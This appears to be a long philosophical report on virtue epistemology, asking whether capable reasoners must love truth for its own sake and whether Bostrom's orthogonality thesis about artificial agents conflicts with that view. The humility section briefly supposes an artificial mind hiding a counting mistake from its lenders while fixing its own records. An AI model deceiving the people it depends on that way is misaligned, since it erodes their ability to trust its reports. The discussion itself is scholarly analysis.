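# Love of Truth and Capable Reasoning: Whether Good Thinkers Must Value Truth for Its Own Sake

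## Intellectual virtue, final goals and the two questions

Virtue epistemology is an approach to the theory of knowledge that starts with thinkers rather than single beliefs. Virtue epistemologists ask what makes someone a good knower, and explain the merits of a belief by the qualities of the person who holds it, which they call intellectual virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* defines these virtues neutrally, as characteristics that promote intellectual flourishing or that make for an excellent thinker. Examples might include a good memory and open-mindedness. Philosophers in the field disagree about whether motive matters too, and in particular about whether an excellent thinker has to care about truth for its own sake.

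Suppose two geologists study the same rocks with equal care, give up a favourite hypothesis equally readily when the evidence turns against it, and are right equally often over their careers. One wants to know how the landscape formed. The other wants the fee that an oil company pays for accurate surveys, and would stop thinking about rocks if the fee stopped. Does the second geologist lack anything, and if so, what?

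The first geologist places final value on knowledge, which means valuing it for its own sake, while the second gives it only instrumental value, as a means to something else. Saying that someone places final value on a thing describes the person and doesn't imply that the thing deserves to be valued. As Pritchard (2021) points out in *Veritic Desire*, a miser values money for its own sake whether or not money deserves it. A person can also value truth in both ways. Someone who loves truth may still look up a train time in order to catch the train, and Pritchard asks only that the person also place a lasting, underlying final value on truth.

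The oil company example comes from Ross (2018), *The Virtue of Curiosity*, which also describes a scientist named Clement. Clement reliably investigates the live controversies in his field, but he has trained himself to do so in order to win recognition and beat his rivals. When an opponent explains a puzzling phenomenon, he feels bitter regret and no pleasure in learning the answer. Ross grants that Clement's curiosity is skilful but concludes that it is not a virtue, because he lacks a non-instrumental appreciation of what he is finding out. On this account, Clement lacks a kind of merit, but whether he also lacks any ability is a further question.

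### Reliabilists and responsibilists

Some philosophers would say that the second geologist has every intellectual virtue the first one has. Their position goes back to Ernest Sosa, who brought intellectual virtue into the modern theory of knowledge in *The Raft and the Pyramid* (1980). Sosa wanted to use it to settle a dispute about justification. Foundationalists held that knowledge rests on secure basic beliefs, as a pyramid rests on its base, while coherentists held that beliefs support one another without a foundation, like the planks of a raft. Sosa proposed that justification belongs primarily to stable dispositions for acquiring beliefs, because these dispositions help us reach the truth, and secondarily to particular beliefs, because they come from such dispositions.

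In a later essay, *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Sosa defines an intellectual virtue more exactly as a competence by which a person would mostly attain truth and avoid error within a certain field of propositions and under certain conditions. Good eyesight is such a competence for propositions about the shapes and colours of medium-sized objects in daylight. The definition does not require any particular motive, and both geologists meet it.

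This is virtue reliabilism. John Greco, another of its main defenders, wanted to use the notion of intellectual virtue to define knowledge and to answer the sceptic about the external world. On his definition, to know something is to believe the truth because of one's intellectual virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, his 2002 account also brings in motive, by requiring that a belief come from the dispositions a person shows when trying to believe what is true. But the second geologist also tries to believe what is true, and does so for the fee. Alvin Goldman had earlier explained justified belief as the output of reliable processes, and he still took reliability to be the point of the virtues. In 1992 he held that traits of character have little bearing on the questions most central to such a theory.

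The other camp, the virtue responsibilists, think of intellectual virtues as character traits, similar to courage or kindness. Lorraine Code set out the programme in *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987), in which a chapter on "responsibilist" epistemology opens with Sosa's essay. Code wanted theorists to attend to the personal, active and social sides of knowing, which definitions of knowledge tend to leave out. James Montmarquet (1993) came to the subject from ethics. To explain how we can blame people who do wrong while sincerely thinking they are doing right, he needed an account of how they are responsible for their beliefs. Linda Zagzebski (1996) wanted a definition of knowledge that would exclude lucky true beliefs, such as a correct belief about the time that someone gets from a stopped clock. Jason Baehr (2011) had a broader interest in a side of personal character that is central to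 good thinking but had, as Baehr (2023) later put it, "slipped through the cracks" between moral philosophy and the theory of knowledge. Zagzebski holds that intellectual virtue requires both a motive for truth and reliable success, while Baehr requires only the motive.

Reliabilists and responsibilists are less divided than their labels suggest. Reliabilists mostly discuss eyesight and memory, but their definition of intellectual virtue includes any stable quality that leads to truth, and Baehr observes in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that scientific discoveries usually owe more to persistence and ingenuity than to sharp eyes. When the lights go out in your study at night, you know at once that the room has gone dark, without any love of truth being involved. Because of cases like this, several responsibilists now accept two kinds of intellectual virtue and require love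 of truth only for virtues of character. That narrower requirement is still common, and in *Must We Love Epistemic Goods?*, Crerar (2021) describes it as widely held before disputing it.

A reliabilist can respond to the case of the geologist who wants the fee with an argument from Ahlstrom-Vij (2015). In *Against the Bifurcation of Virtue*, he argues that a motive has epistemic value if and only if it makes the thinker more reliable. He imagines that we can give a woman named Sandy either some knowledge or the same knowledge plus a desire for knowledge, and he grants that adding the desire has some appeal. If the knowledge is everything there is to know, however, he thinks we could choose either option, which would make no sense if the desire were good in itself. He admits that this sets one intuition against another, and he breaks the tie in favour of the theory with fewer basic values.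 But the omniscient case seems to be weak evidence, since Sandy has nothing left to learn, and a responsibilist with a firm intuition about the ordinary case need not give it up for a simpler theory.

Zagzebski has an argument for the other side. A good cup of coffee is no better because a reliable machine made it. Likewise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her point, a reliable method adds nothing to the value of a true belief. If knowledge is worth more than true belief, the extra worth must come from something else, which she thinks is the virtuous agency of the knower. That may be right, but both sides are arguing about worth, and neither claims that the machine's reliability changes the taste of the coffee.

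### The orthogonality thesis

Whether motive affects ability, and not just credit, matters a good deal for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about artificial agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent. His examples include a mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate more decimal places of pi.

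Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still plan superbly around his preference, and that is enough for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. He defines intelligence this narrowly because he wants to foresee what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful while failing every philosopher's standard of reasonableness.

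The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that just storing or checking them would cripple the agent, then defends the thesis for all other goals. Neither exception helps a responsibilist, because wanting as many paperclips as possible is a simple goal that refers to neither the agent's intelligence nor truth.

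Bostrom says that many kinds of agents will want information because it helps them get other things, but that an agent need not value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes. An agent that doesn't has no general reason to seek knowledge it cannot use. In his conclusion, he says we cannot assume that a superintelligence will share final values that people associate with wisdom and intellectual development, such as scientific curiosity and humility.

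Those are close to the traits that responsibilists consider central to a good mind, so their view seems to challenge Bostrom's. The argument would be that an excellent intellect includes a love of truth, and a highly capable reasoner has an excellent intellect, so every highly capable reasoner loves truth. The part of Bostrom's graph that should contain brilliant minds with no final interest in truth would then be empty.

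As it stands, the argument uses "excellent" in two senses. Clement and the second geologist reason very well about means and ends, so they count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense, but a responsibilist such as Ross still denies that they are intellectually virtuous. Montmarquet counted Ptolemy and Einstein as more or less equally virtuous thinkers, although Einstein was much more successful at reaching the truth. Virtue in Montmarquet's sense therefore cannot be a measure of how well a mind gets things right.

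Bostrom's definition does not answer the challenge, however, because very good instrumental reasoning across many subjects may still depend on a love of truth. Whether it does is a question about how minds work, and nobody can settle it by defining "intelligence" to exclude a love of truth or "virtue" to include one.

### Necessity and constraint

The rest of this report treats two questions separately. Both concern a highly capable reasoner, meaning an agent that forms accurate beliefs and good plans across many subjects. The necessity question is whether such an agent must value truth, or another epistemic good such as knowledge or understanding, for its own sake. The constraint question is whether valuing it that way would limit the agent's practical goals, by ruling some of them out or by restricting how the agent pursues them.

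The word "must" in the necessity question can mean quite different things. It may be a matter of definition. If "intellectual virtue" means, among other things, loving truth, then the virtuous thinker must love truth by definition. The geologist who works for the fee may then lose the title of virtuous inquirer with no change in the accuracy of the surveys, just as a sprinter who accepts prize money may lose the title of amateur without running any slower.

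The functional claim is that no other motive would work as well as valuing truth for its own sake, because a reasoner that valued truth only as a means would cut corners, miss things or stop too early. One agent that reasons as well as any other and has no final interest in truth would refute the strict form of this claim, but a weaker form, on which other motives usually do worse, could survive. Zagzebski has defended a related view. She holds that reflective people trust that they do better when they try harder and watch themselves more closely. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that self-scrutiny is open to self-serving bias, so the extra effort only sometimes raises reliability.

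Finally, "must" can express a forecast, as in "she must be home by now". The claim is then that capable minds are likely to love truth, given how they come about. This could be true even if the love of truth contributed nothing to their reasoning. Pritchard holds that people are not born with this love but acquire it through habit and by copying people they admire. If the schooling that makes able scholars also makes them love truth, most able scholars will love truth, but a survey of them would not show that they needed to. Counterexamples do little damage to a forecast, because it depends on how often each kind of mind arises and why.

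Only the functional claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible in principle. Bostrom says outright that the thesis does not make every combination of intelligence and final goals easy to build. Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory, agents that people could build, and agents that a particular team with particular methods will build. He expects the last group to have a narrow range of goals. Someone could therefore accept the whole thesis and still bet that the first very capable artificial reasoners will value truth for its own sake.

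Suppose that the answer to the necessity question is yes, in whichever sense. The constraint question remains open, as a small model shows. Let an agent score each plan by

U = G + λE,

where G is how well the plan serves its practical goal, E is how much knowledge the plan yields, and λ is the weight that the agent gives to knowledge for its own sake. A yes to the necessity question guarantees only that λ is greater than zero. The agent will give up some G only when the knowledge it gains is worth at least as much to it, so its total sacrifice of G can never exceed λ times the largest difference in E between any two plans. With a small λ the agent acts almost exactly like one that cares about G and nothing else. A large λ may cost G very little too, if the plan that is best for the practical goal also happens to teach the agent a great deal.

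A person can hold a value as an absolute rule instead of weighing it against other values. They might, for example, refuse to deceive themselves under any circumstances. But that rule governs how they form beliefs, and it would take a further argument to show that it limits what they do with those beliefs. Armstrong notes that eminent scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit. He offers the list as a hint about intelligence and ethics, and it doesn't show how much any of these people loved truth. Still, it would be strange to blame Newton's vindictiveness on too little interest in how the world works.

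## How a motive for truth is built into the intellectual virtues

Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) gives the most detailed version of the idea that good thinkers love truth. She defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired excellence with two parts, a characteristic motive to bring about some end and reliable success in bringing it about. The definition covers intellectual virtues because she takes them to be a kind of moral virtue. By a motive she means an emotion or feeling that starts an action and directs it towards an end. People mostly act on motives without thinking about them, so an open-minded person need not be thinking about truth while she listens to a critic.

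Intellectual virtues then have motives at two levels. All of them include a general desire for what Zagzebski calls "cognitive contact with reality", which covers true belief, knowledge and understanding. Each virtue also has a specific aim. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the open-minded person aims to consider other people's views on their merits even when they conflict with hers, and the intellectually courageous person aims to persist in a belief or an inquiry when others press her to give it up. The specific aim grows out of the general desire. The open-minded person, for example, wants to hear objections because she wants to know how things are. To have the virtue, she must also reliably hear objections fairly and reach the truth.

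A person can have some parts of an intellectual virtue without the others. A man might love truth and sincerely want to hear objections, but interrupt every critic within ten seconds. He has both the general and the particular motive, but he isn't open-minded because he fails to hear the objections. A hostage negotiator might take the other side's view as seriously as anyone could, in order to get people out alive. He has the particular motive and achieves its aim, but his general motive is to save lives. Zagzebski would deny that he has the virtue, though it is hard to see what he lacks as a listener. The particular motive guides him during the conversation, and it seems that motives other than love of truth can support it.

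### Virtue without success

James Montmarquet and Jason Baehr drop the demand for success. For Montmarquet, the chief intellectual virtue is epistemic conscientiousness, a desire to reach truth and avoid error. He does not think this desire is enough, since a fanatic may have plenty of it, so he adds three groups of virtues to regulate it. Impartiality includes a willingness to learn from others and a lively sense that one may be wrong. Courage includes pursuing an unpopular line of inquiry until one is convinced it is mistaken. The virtues of sobriety restrain the enthusiast who, "out of sheer love of truth", embraces exciting ideas that the evidence doesn't support.

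Sobriety poses a problem for the view that capable reasoning needs a love of truth. If that love can lead people to believe things too soon, more of it will not always improve their thinking. The geologist who works for the oil company's fee has good reason to be sober, because the company wants accurate surveys rather than exciting ones.

For Montmarquet, these traits are virtues because a person who desires truth would want to have them, not because they are reliable. He thinks that if we learned a demon had arranged the world so that openness and care led people away from the truth, while dogmatism led them towards it, we would not start to regard Galileo as intellectually vicious. Heather Battaly, whom Carter and Gordon quote in *Openmindedness and Truth*, would still call Aristotle open-minded even if most of the beliefs his open-mindedness gave him were false. But a person who desires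 truth only for the money would want these traits too, so Montmarquet's test picks out traits that are useful to inquirers of every kind and gives no special place to those who value truth for its own sake.

Baehr (2011), in *The Inquiring Mind*, traces the intellectual virtues, including carefulness, open-mindedness and humility, to a deep and abiding desire for knowledge and understanding. One of his examples is the young Abraham Lincoln, who walked six miles to borrow a grammar book and later worked through six books of Euclid. Another is Frederick Douglass, whose master forbade him to learn to read, and who traded bread to hungry white boys for lessons while out on errands.

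Lincoln and Douglass both showed extraordinary persistence, but their stories are less clear as evidence about motive. The biographer whom Baehr quotes says that Lincoln taught himself surveying to take a job as a deputy surveyor, and Douglass, as an enslaved boy, had urgent practical reasons to want to read. Both men may well have valued knowledge for its own sake as well as for its practical use, but nobody watching Lincoln work through a book on surveying could have told which motive kept him at it.

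If virtue does not require success, a virtuous thinker may not be a capable one. On Zagzebski's account, virtue guarantees reliability, but only because she defines virtue as requiring both reliability and a motive for truth. This leaves open whether the motive produces the reliability.

### The lawyer

Pritchard calls the love of truth "veritic desire", a lasting aspiration to get things right and to avoid deceit, including self-deceit. It shapes a person's beliefs, doubts and assertions without her having to reflect on it. He uses it to distinguish intellectual virtue from intellectual skill, which people can use for any purpose.

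Pritchard's example is a lawyer who mounts a superb defence of her client. She cares whether what she says is true only where her story needs some truth to be plausible. Pritchard grants that her cognitive skills are prodigious but concludes that her performance does not manifest intellectual virtue, since she values truth only as a means to winning. Crerar disputes the requirement to value truth for its own sake, but the lawyer fails to meet it on the accounts of Zagzebski, Baehr and Pritchard.

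The lawyer must know a great deal, however little she cares about truth. Her story will fail unless she knows what the witnesses saw, which documents the prosecution holds and what the jurors are likely to believe. She would lose if she deceived herself about any of this. She is indifferent to whether what she says in court is true, and to any fact that has no bearing on the verdict.

An equally skilled colleague who has veritic desire would prepare the same case as carefully as she does. After the acquittal, the colleague would go on wondering who committed the crime, while the first lawyer would lose interest. The colleague might also refuse to tell the jury a misleading story, but that is less certain, because wanting to have true beliefs oneself is different from wanting other people to have them.

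### Blades of grass and telephone numbers

Anyone who thinks that good thinkers love truth has to explain which truths they love. Good thinkers can't simply want as many true beliefs as possible, because some truths are trivial, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Pritchard points out that a person could collect thousands of truths by touring cafés and memorizing the menus. Serious science is slow and may produce few truths or none, so someone who wanted only a large number would choose the cafés. It is also unclear how to count beliefs. Someone who looks at the sign above a coffee shop might have one belief about it, or separate beliefs about its colour, shape and distance. Carter and Gordon describe an even easier way to collect truths than memorizing menus. Their character Sansa takes one true belief, P, and goes on to believe "P or Q", "P or Q or R" and so on, gaining a new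 true belief each time without learning anything.

In *For the Love of Truth?*, Sosa (2001) imagines a dentist's waiting room where the only thing to read is a telephone book. If people wanted truths indiscriminately, it would be irrational to doze off rather than read the many truths in it. Sosa reports that he does not care at all which number is at the top of page 245.

Sosa then looks for a more sensible desire. Perhaps people want their beliefs to be true the way they want their walks to be safe, which doesn't involve wanting more walks. He accepts that people have this desire but doubts that it can directly guide them. The rule "if p is true, believe p" is no help until you think that p is true, and by then you already believe it.

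A desire for truth does better when it belongs to a question that someone already wants to answer. A person who wants the truth about whether p wants the following, where B(p) means that she believes p:

if p, then B(p); and if not-p, then B(not-p).

Sosa calls this wanting the truth "as such", which he distinguishes from wanting truth for its own sake. Suppose you want to know in advance whether a certain number will win the lottery. You want the correct answer, whichever it is, but you may want it only so you can buy the right ticket.

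The distinction removes much of the reason to think a love of truth is indispensable. Wanting the correct answer, whatever it is, is good protection against wishful thinking, and the gambler has this desire.

Sosa doubts that knowledge requires even this much. He describes a person who believes, on ample evidence, that her dead parents cared for her at least slightly. The opposite belief would be so painful that she would have ignored or explained away any contrary evidence, but none ever turns up or easily could. Sosa thinks she knows her parents cared for her, although she does not want the truth on this question whatever it may be. He also thinks her readiness to explain evidence away is an intellectual vice.

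Both verdicts seem right. She can be trusted on this subject only because the facts happen to suit her. A reasoner that has to be accurate about many subjects will eventually meet unwelcome facts, so on most questions it needs the two-sided desire or some mechanism with the same effect. Sosa's gambler shows that it could have this without valuing truth for its own sake.

Love of truth might work less directly, by leading people to adopt good methods of forming beliefs. Sosa replies that a person who adopts a method for this reason must believe that it leads to truth. That belief must come from a good method too, and so on. He thinks the series can only end in ways of perceiving, remembering and reasoning that the person never chose for any reason. He even allows that a "Swampman", a fully formed adult created by lightning in the Florida Everglades, could know things from the start. Swampman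 would need no history of pursuing truth, only a stable nature that puts him in touch with the facts.

### Understanding the fundamental nature of reality

Pritchard deals with trivial truths by clarifying what a lover of truth wants. Given a choice between a truth about the deep structure of the universe and one about the grass on the lawn, she will prefer the first, and Pritchard insists that she prefers it because she loves truth. He therefore won't describe her as loving both truth and importance. If "important" means useful, the truth about the grass might be more useful, and she would still choose the one about the universe. If it means some further intellectual value separate from truth, nobody has explained what that value is.

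He proposes instead that a love of truth starts out crude and that people refine it into a desire to understand the fundamental nature of reality. He chooses the word "understand" because understanding involves grasping how truths fit together. You can know a result in theoretical physics because a physicist assured you of it, without understanding it at all.

To show that he hasn't added a second value, Pritchard compares the virtuous thinker to a mapmaker. A map that shows every pebble on one beach but leaves out the coastline is a poor map. In his view, an accurate map just is one that gets the fundamental features right, so the mapmaker's drive to get them right is not separate from the drive for accuracy. He also uses the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a television set without knowing it. Truman has plenty of true beliefs, such as what the capital of France is and what he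 is doing today. But his wife and friends are actors, and he is wrong about the basic facts of his life.

Truman's case is convincing, but the comparison with maps helps Pritchard less than he thinks. A walker's map of footpaths and a geologist's map of the rock beneath them may be equally accurate. Which features are essential depends on what the map is for. Pritchard says that the cartographer wants the features that let her map the terrain "usefully". If what counts as fundamental also depends on purpose, then it depends on practical value, which he wanted to exclude. He could reply that some facts, such as those of basic physics, are fundamental regardless of anyone's purposes. But that would make it harder to explain how a historian of one small town loves truth, and Pritchard wants a broad account, since he counts film criticism and the classification of birds among the relevant subjects.

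His answer also makes it harder to argue that a capable reasoner must love truth. The desire Pritchard describes is admirable, but much capable reasoning doesn't depend on it. Running a hospital requires thousands of facts as dull as telephone numbers, and Pritchard's lover of truth looks these up for the same practical reasons as everyone else. A surgeon may be excellent without giving any thought to the fundamental nature of reality.

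### What reliabilists have to concede

Brogaard (2023), in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that the reliabilists Sosa and Greco cannot avoid including a motive for truth in their own theories. Part of the dispute concerns Zagzebski's definition of knowledge, on which you know something when you have the motive that belongs to some intellectual virtue, do what a person with that virtue would probably do, and reach the truth as a result. You do not need to have the virtue itself, so young children can know things.

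Greco objected that even this is too much to require. If you are crossing a street in good light, look to your left and see a large truck coming, surely you know that it is coming, whether or not you have any motive to be careful or open-minded. Brogaard replies that you do have a relevant motive, because you would not have looked unless you wanted to find out whether there was traffic. She contrasts you with a driver who takes her usual motorway exit on the way home without noticing. This driver has no desire to discover what she is doing, and Brogaard says that she doesn't know she is taking the exit. The reply works for the truck example, but it doesn't obviously work for the person whose study suddenly goes dark, who had not wanted to find out anything.

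Brogaard has a better case against the reliabilists' later theories. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), Greco requires knowers to be responsible as well as reliable. He wants to deny knowledge to people like Samantha, a clairvoyant invented by Laurence BonJour. Her completely reliable powers lead her to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but she ignores many news reports and apparently live pictures that place him in Washington. The reports are a hoax, but she has no reason to suspect this. Greco calls her belief irresponsible, and responsibility in his sense involves the same motive for truth as his 2002 account.

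Sosa more firmly resists building a motive for truth into the intellectual virtues. His later work ranks knowledge in grades, and to reach the grade he calls "knowing full well," a person must judge competently whether conditions are good enough for her to make up her mind. At dusk, for example, she may be able to tell that the object ahead is a car but not that it is black. Judging this competently takes a conscientious attitude to the risk of error, and Sosa counts that attitude as a trait of character. But he writes that "loving motivation is irrelevant" to the theory of knowledge.

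Brogaard gives two reasons why Sosa cannot stop there. Sosa credits the success to the knower as her own doing, and Brogaard thinks this is right only if the knower has made believing the truth one of her own ends. Brogaard also thinks that a character trait without a motive makes no sense. A man who tells the truth only because he fears getting caught in a lie is not honest. Likewise, in her example, a pilot named Harry is supposed to check the fuel tank himself, but he is in a hurry and asks his co-pilot, who correctly tells him that it is full. Harry's belief is true and comes from a reliable source, but he does not know full well that the tank is full, because he didn't care enough about the risk of being wrong. Brogaard says that caring about that risk means caring about believing truly.

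She seems to be right, but she is careful not to overstate what this proves. She agrees with Sosa that people can pursue knowledge, and want to believe the truth, entirely for the sake of some other good. A conscientious pilot, for example, checks the fuel tank because he does not want to crash. So Sosa's gambler also has the motive that she finds in the reliabilists' theories.

### Open-mindedness

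Wayne Riggs begins his account of open-mindedness by asking how you can be open-minded about something you firmly believe, since taking the opposite view seriously seems to involve doubting your own. Kwong (2015) explains in *Open-Mindedness as Engagement* that Riggs borrows his answer from Jonathan Adler, for whom open-mindedness is an attitude towards oneself as a believer rather than towards the particular belief. For example, a doctor can be sure of a diagnosis and also know that doctors who feel sure are sometimes wrong.

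Riggs thinks that this awareness will have little effect unless the open-minded person also makes a habit of learning where her thinking tends to go wrong and watching for signs that it is going wrong now. He applies this even to someone who has mastered all the other intellectual virtues. She too has biases and blind spots, which give her a reason to listen to worse thinkers, even though she might expect to waste her time or exchange a truth for a falsehood.

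Baehr wants a definition of open-mindedness that also covers cases without conflict. A judge may have no opinion about a trial and no stake in its outcome, and still hear the opening arguments with an open mind. Physics students who have learned Einstein's special theory of relativity must rely less on common sense before they can follow the general theory, and they can do this without weighing any objection. On Baehr's definition, an open-minded person is willing, and within limits able, to move beyond her default standpoint to take a different one seriously. Kwong defines open-mindedness as a willingness to make room for new ideas and give them serious thought. Alsharif and Symons (2020), in *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue*, define it more narrowly as a disposition to resist the bad effects of confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

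Most of what these philosophers describe is skill, such as learning where one's blind spots are, noticing a bias at work, setting a standpoint aside and stating an opponent's argument as well as the opponent could. Baehr adds a motive with the word "willing" and the desire for truth that he finds behind the willingness. *Being Openminded about Openmindedness* requires less, defining open-mindedness as impartiality, on the model of an idealized judge who gives each new claim a chance to enter her beliefs without fear or favour. Kwong (2015) uses motive to distinguish open-mindedness that aims at truth or knowledge, which is an epistemic virtue, from open-mindedness that expresses a moral motive. On this view, two people could listen in exactly the same way but have different virtues because their motives differ.

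Someone who had all the skill of a good thinker but did not value truth for its own sake would reason carefully only when she had some other motive to. An investor who will lose a fortune if her forecast is wrong has every reason to look for the best argument against it, and she may well listen to her critics more patiently than a scholar would. But if she had no final interest in truth, she would not reopen the question of who wrote Shakespeare's plays when the answer made no practical difference to her. She would also leave alone a comfortable belief about her ancestors if it could never harm her.

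Skill at reasoning and love of truth differ more clearly when a false belief is useful. A salesman who sincerely overrates his product may sell more of it. If he loves truth, he still has a reason to test the product, but if he has only the skill and suspects the test would disappoint him, he has a reason to avoid it. This may or may not make him a worse reasoner overall. He also has to decide how much stock to order, and if his inflated opinion of the product leads him to order too much, he will regret it.

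Conversely, a love of truth won't make someone much more open-minded if she has little of the skill, because wanting to be free of bias does not show her where her biases are.

### Does open-mindedness lead to truth?

Carter and Gordon raise a more basic problem, which is that open-mindedness helps people reach the truth only under certain conditions. If a person's beliefs about physics are mostly false, it is better for her to be open-minded. But if they are mostly true, she will keep them if she is dogmatic, whereas a persuasive crank may talk her out of some if she is open-minded. When it comes to forming new beliefs, credulous people do just as well as open-minded ones in a place where everybody is honest and well informed. Carter and Gordon find this dependence on conditions puzzling in a trait that comes near the top of everyone's list of intellectual virtues. They think that intellectual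 courage and honesty help without such conditions. About courage, at least, this seems doubtful, since standing by a belief under pressure leads to truth only if the belief is true.

A small calculation makes the conditions clearer. Let c be the probability that a person is right about some yes-or-no question. If she reconsiders, she corrects a mistake with probability r and gives up a truth with probability m. Reconsidering then changes her chance of being right by

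(1 − c)r − cm.

Let r be 0.5 and m be 0.05. If c is 0.6, reconsidering raises her chance of being right by 17 percentage points. If c is 0.95, reconsidering lowers it by a little over 2 points, even though she is ten times as likely to correct a belief if it is wrong as she is to abandon it if it is right.

Baehr deals with this by counting open-minded activity as virtuous only when the person can reasonably believe that it may help her reach the truth. Whether she can depends on how good her grounds are for the belief being challenged, for her own reliability in the field and for her critic's reliability. In the calculation, the quality of her grounds and her own reliability affect c, and her critic's reliability affects r and m. Her motive has no term of its own, but a love of truth might raise r by making her work harder on the objection, or raise m if, like Montmarquet's enthusiast, she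 is too easily persuaded by new ideas.

Carter and Gordon reject Baehr's condition because they think it starts a regress. To be open-minded about a claim, they argue, a person must also be open-minded about her grounds, her own reliability and her critic's reliability. Baehr's condition then requires that it be reasonable for her to think this further open-mindedness will help, which depends on more judgements of the same kind, without end. The regress looks less serious if open-mindedness is a readiness to reconsider. An astronomer who deletes an email about the flat earth relies on her low opinion of the sender. She can be ready to revise that opinion if she learns something surprising about the sender, without having to review it now or assess that review in turn.

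Montmarquet and Battaly could also defend open-mindedness as a virtue on the grounds that the open-minded person aims at truth, whether or not she reaches it. Carter and Gordon answer with an imaginary man named Victor, who wants to believe as many truths as possible. He devotes his life to learning everything that happened in Kuntsevo, Russia, between 1934 and 1954. He pursues each question about it with a completely open mind, but dogmatically refuses to consider any other subject.

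Victor's motive for truth is extremely strong, yet his open-mindedness is clearly flawed. Carter and Gordon conclude that if open-mindedness is to remain a virtue, truth cannot be the only basic intellectual good, and they suggest understanding or wisdom as further goods. Taylor (2016), in *Open-Mindedness*, likewise argues that open-minded people seek understanding as well as knowledge of single facts. Baehr's chapter *Intellectual Virtues and Truth, Understanding, and Wisdom* proposes theoretical wisdom as the aim of the character virtues. Pritchard could say that Victor has the crude love of truth but never refined it. On any of these accounts, a person can love truth without limit and still choose his questions very badly. An ordinary practical ambition, such as becoming a doctor, would at least have led Victor to questions beyond Kuntsevo.

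### Intellectual humility

Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, in *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), explain intellectual humility almost entirely in terms of motive. They define it as an unusually low concern for the kind of importance people gain when their colleagues regard them as talented and accomplished. In the best case, an interest in knowledge for its own sake displaces that concern. One of their examples is the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in lectures criticized his own earlier statements as though a stranger had made them. A vain philosopher would have defended the statements and might have come to believe the defence.

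On this account, humility helps mainly because a humble person isn't distracted by concern for status, and love of truth is only one possible reason for lacking that concern. An agent that never cared about status would have no such concern to crowd out. Bostrom's imaginary mind that wants only to count the sand on Boracay would give up a mistaken count at once, without embarrassment. It might still want a reputation for accuracy, say so that people would lend it equipment, but it could then hide the mistake from its lenders and correct it in its own records. People seem to be bad at hiding a mistake from others without also hiding it from themselves, because vanity affects what they believe as well as what they admit. Humility may therefore help human thinkers more than it would help a thinker without vanity.

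Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder, in *Intellectual Humility* (2017), give skill a larger role in the trait. In their view, humble people are properly attentive to their intellectual limitations and "own" them. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it to others, caring about it and taking it seriously, and feeling regret about it without hostility. Spotting a limitation and tracing one's mistakes back to it are skills, while caring and regret are part of motive. They add that owning one's limitations is an intellectual virtue only when it comes from a proper motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as truth and understanding.

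A weather forecaster whose salary depends on her accuracy can have most of this without valuing truth for its own sake. She keeps records of where her forecasts fail, learns that she is poor at predicting fog and asks a colleague for help. She may regret her failures only because they reduce her income. If her employer paid her to sound confident, she might stop telling the public about her weakness with fog, though she would still allow for it when planning her own journeys. She also has no reason to take seriously a limitation that never affects her forecasts, such as an inability to follow poetry, which a lover of understanding might mind very much.

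In *Intellectual Humility as Attitude* (2018), Alessandra Tanesini locates the motive in the function that a person's view of herself serves. She uses "attitude" as social psychologists do, to mean a lasting evaluation of something, in this case a person's own mind and its abilities. Humility consists of modesty about her intellectual successes and acceptance of her limitations. These attitudes count as humility when they help her to know herself and express what she values. Other attitudes protect self-esteem or help a person fit in with a group.

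Two colleagues may both say they are weak at statistics, one because he wants to know when to ask for help and the other because he has noticed that people like modest colleagues. If they move to an office where everybody admires confidence, the second will probably start saying he is good at statistics. The first will keep asking for help, whether he loves truth or merely wants his results to be right.

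## Whether excellent inquiry needs the love of truth

At the start of his paper on veritic desire, Pritchard says that a love of truth is part of the definition of the intellectual virtues. On such a definition, virtuous thinkers must love truth only because of what "intellectual virtue" means, but it is easy to mistake this for a discovery about how people think. Suppose someone notices that careful, persistent and fair-minded people are the best at finding things out. She calls these traits intellectual virtues, recalls that intellectual virtues include a love of truth, and concludes that the best inquirers love truth. But she observed only that these people were careful, persistent and fair-minded, and she assumed that they loved truth when she called those traits intellectual virtues.

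To escape this trap, a responsibilist has to show that the motive explains something about intellectual virtue. *Must We Love Epistemic Goods?* questions three reasons for thinking it does: that a love of epistemic goods explains the scope of an intellectual virtue, the quality of the performance it produces, or the virtue's value. Scope and quality clearly matter to how capable a thinker is, but value may not.

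### Breadth of interest

A fair-minded person listens to the other side about politics, gardening and household disputes as well as questions that affect her income. A general love of truth would explain this breadth, since there are truths to get right on every subject. Practical goals seem to apply to fewer subjects. A chemist who is careful only to earn a bonus may believe any rumour he hears outside work.

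Some practical goals, however, require knowledge of many subjects. The mayor of a large city has to know about sewage, epidemics, bond markets and her rivals' plans, and she can't tell in advance which neglected subject will cause the next crisis. If she wants to stay in office, she is better off being careful by habit than working out each time whether care is worth the effort.

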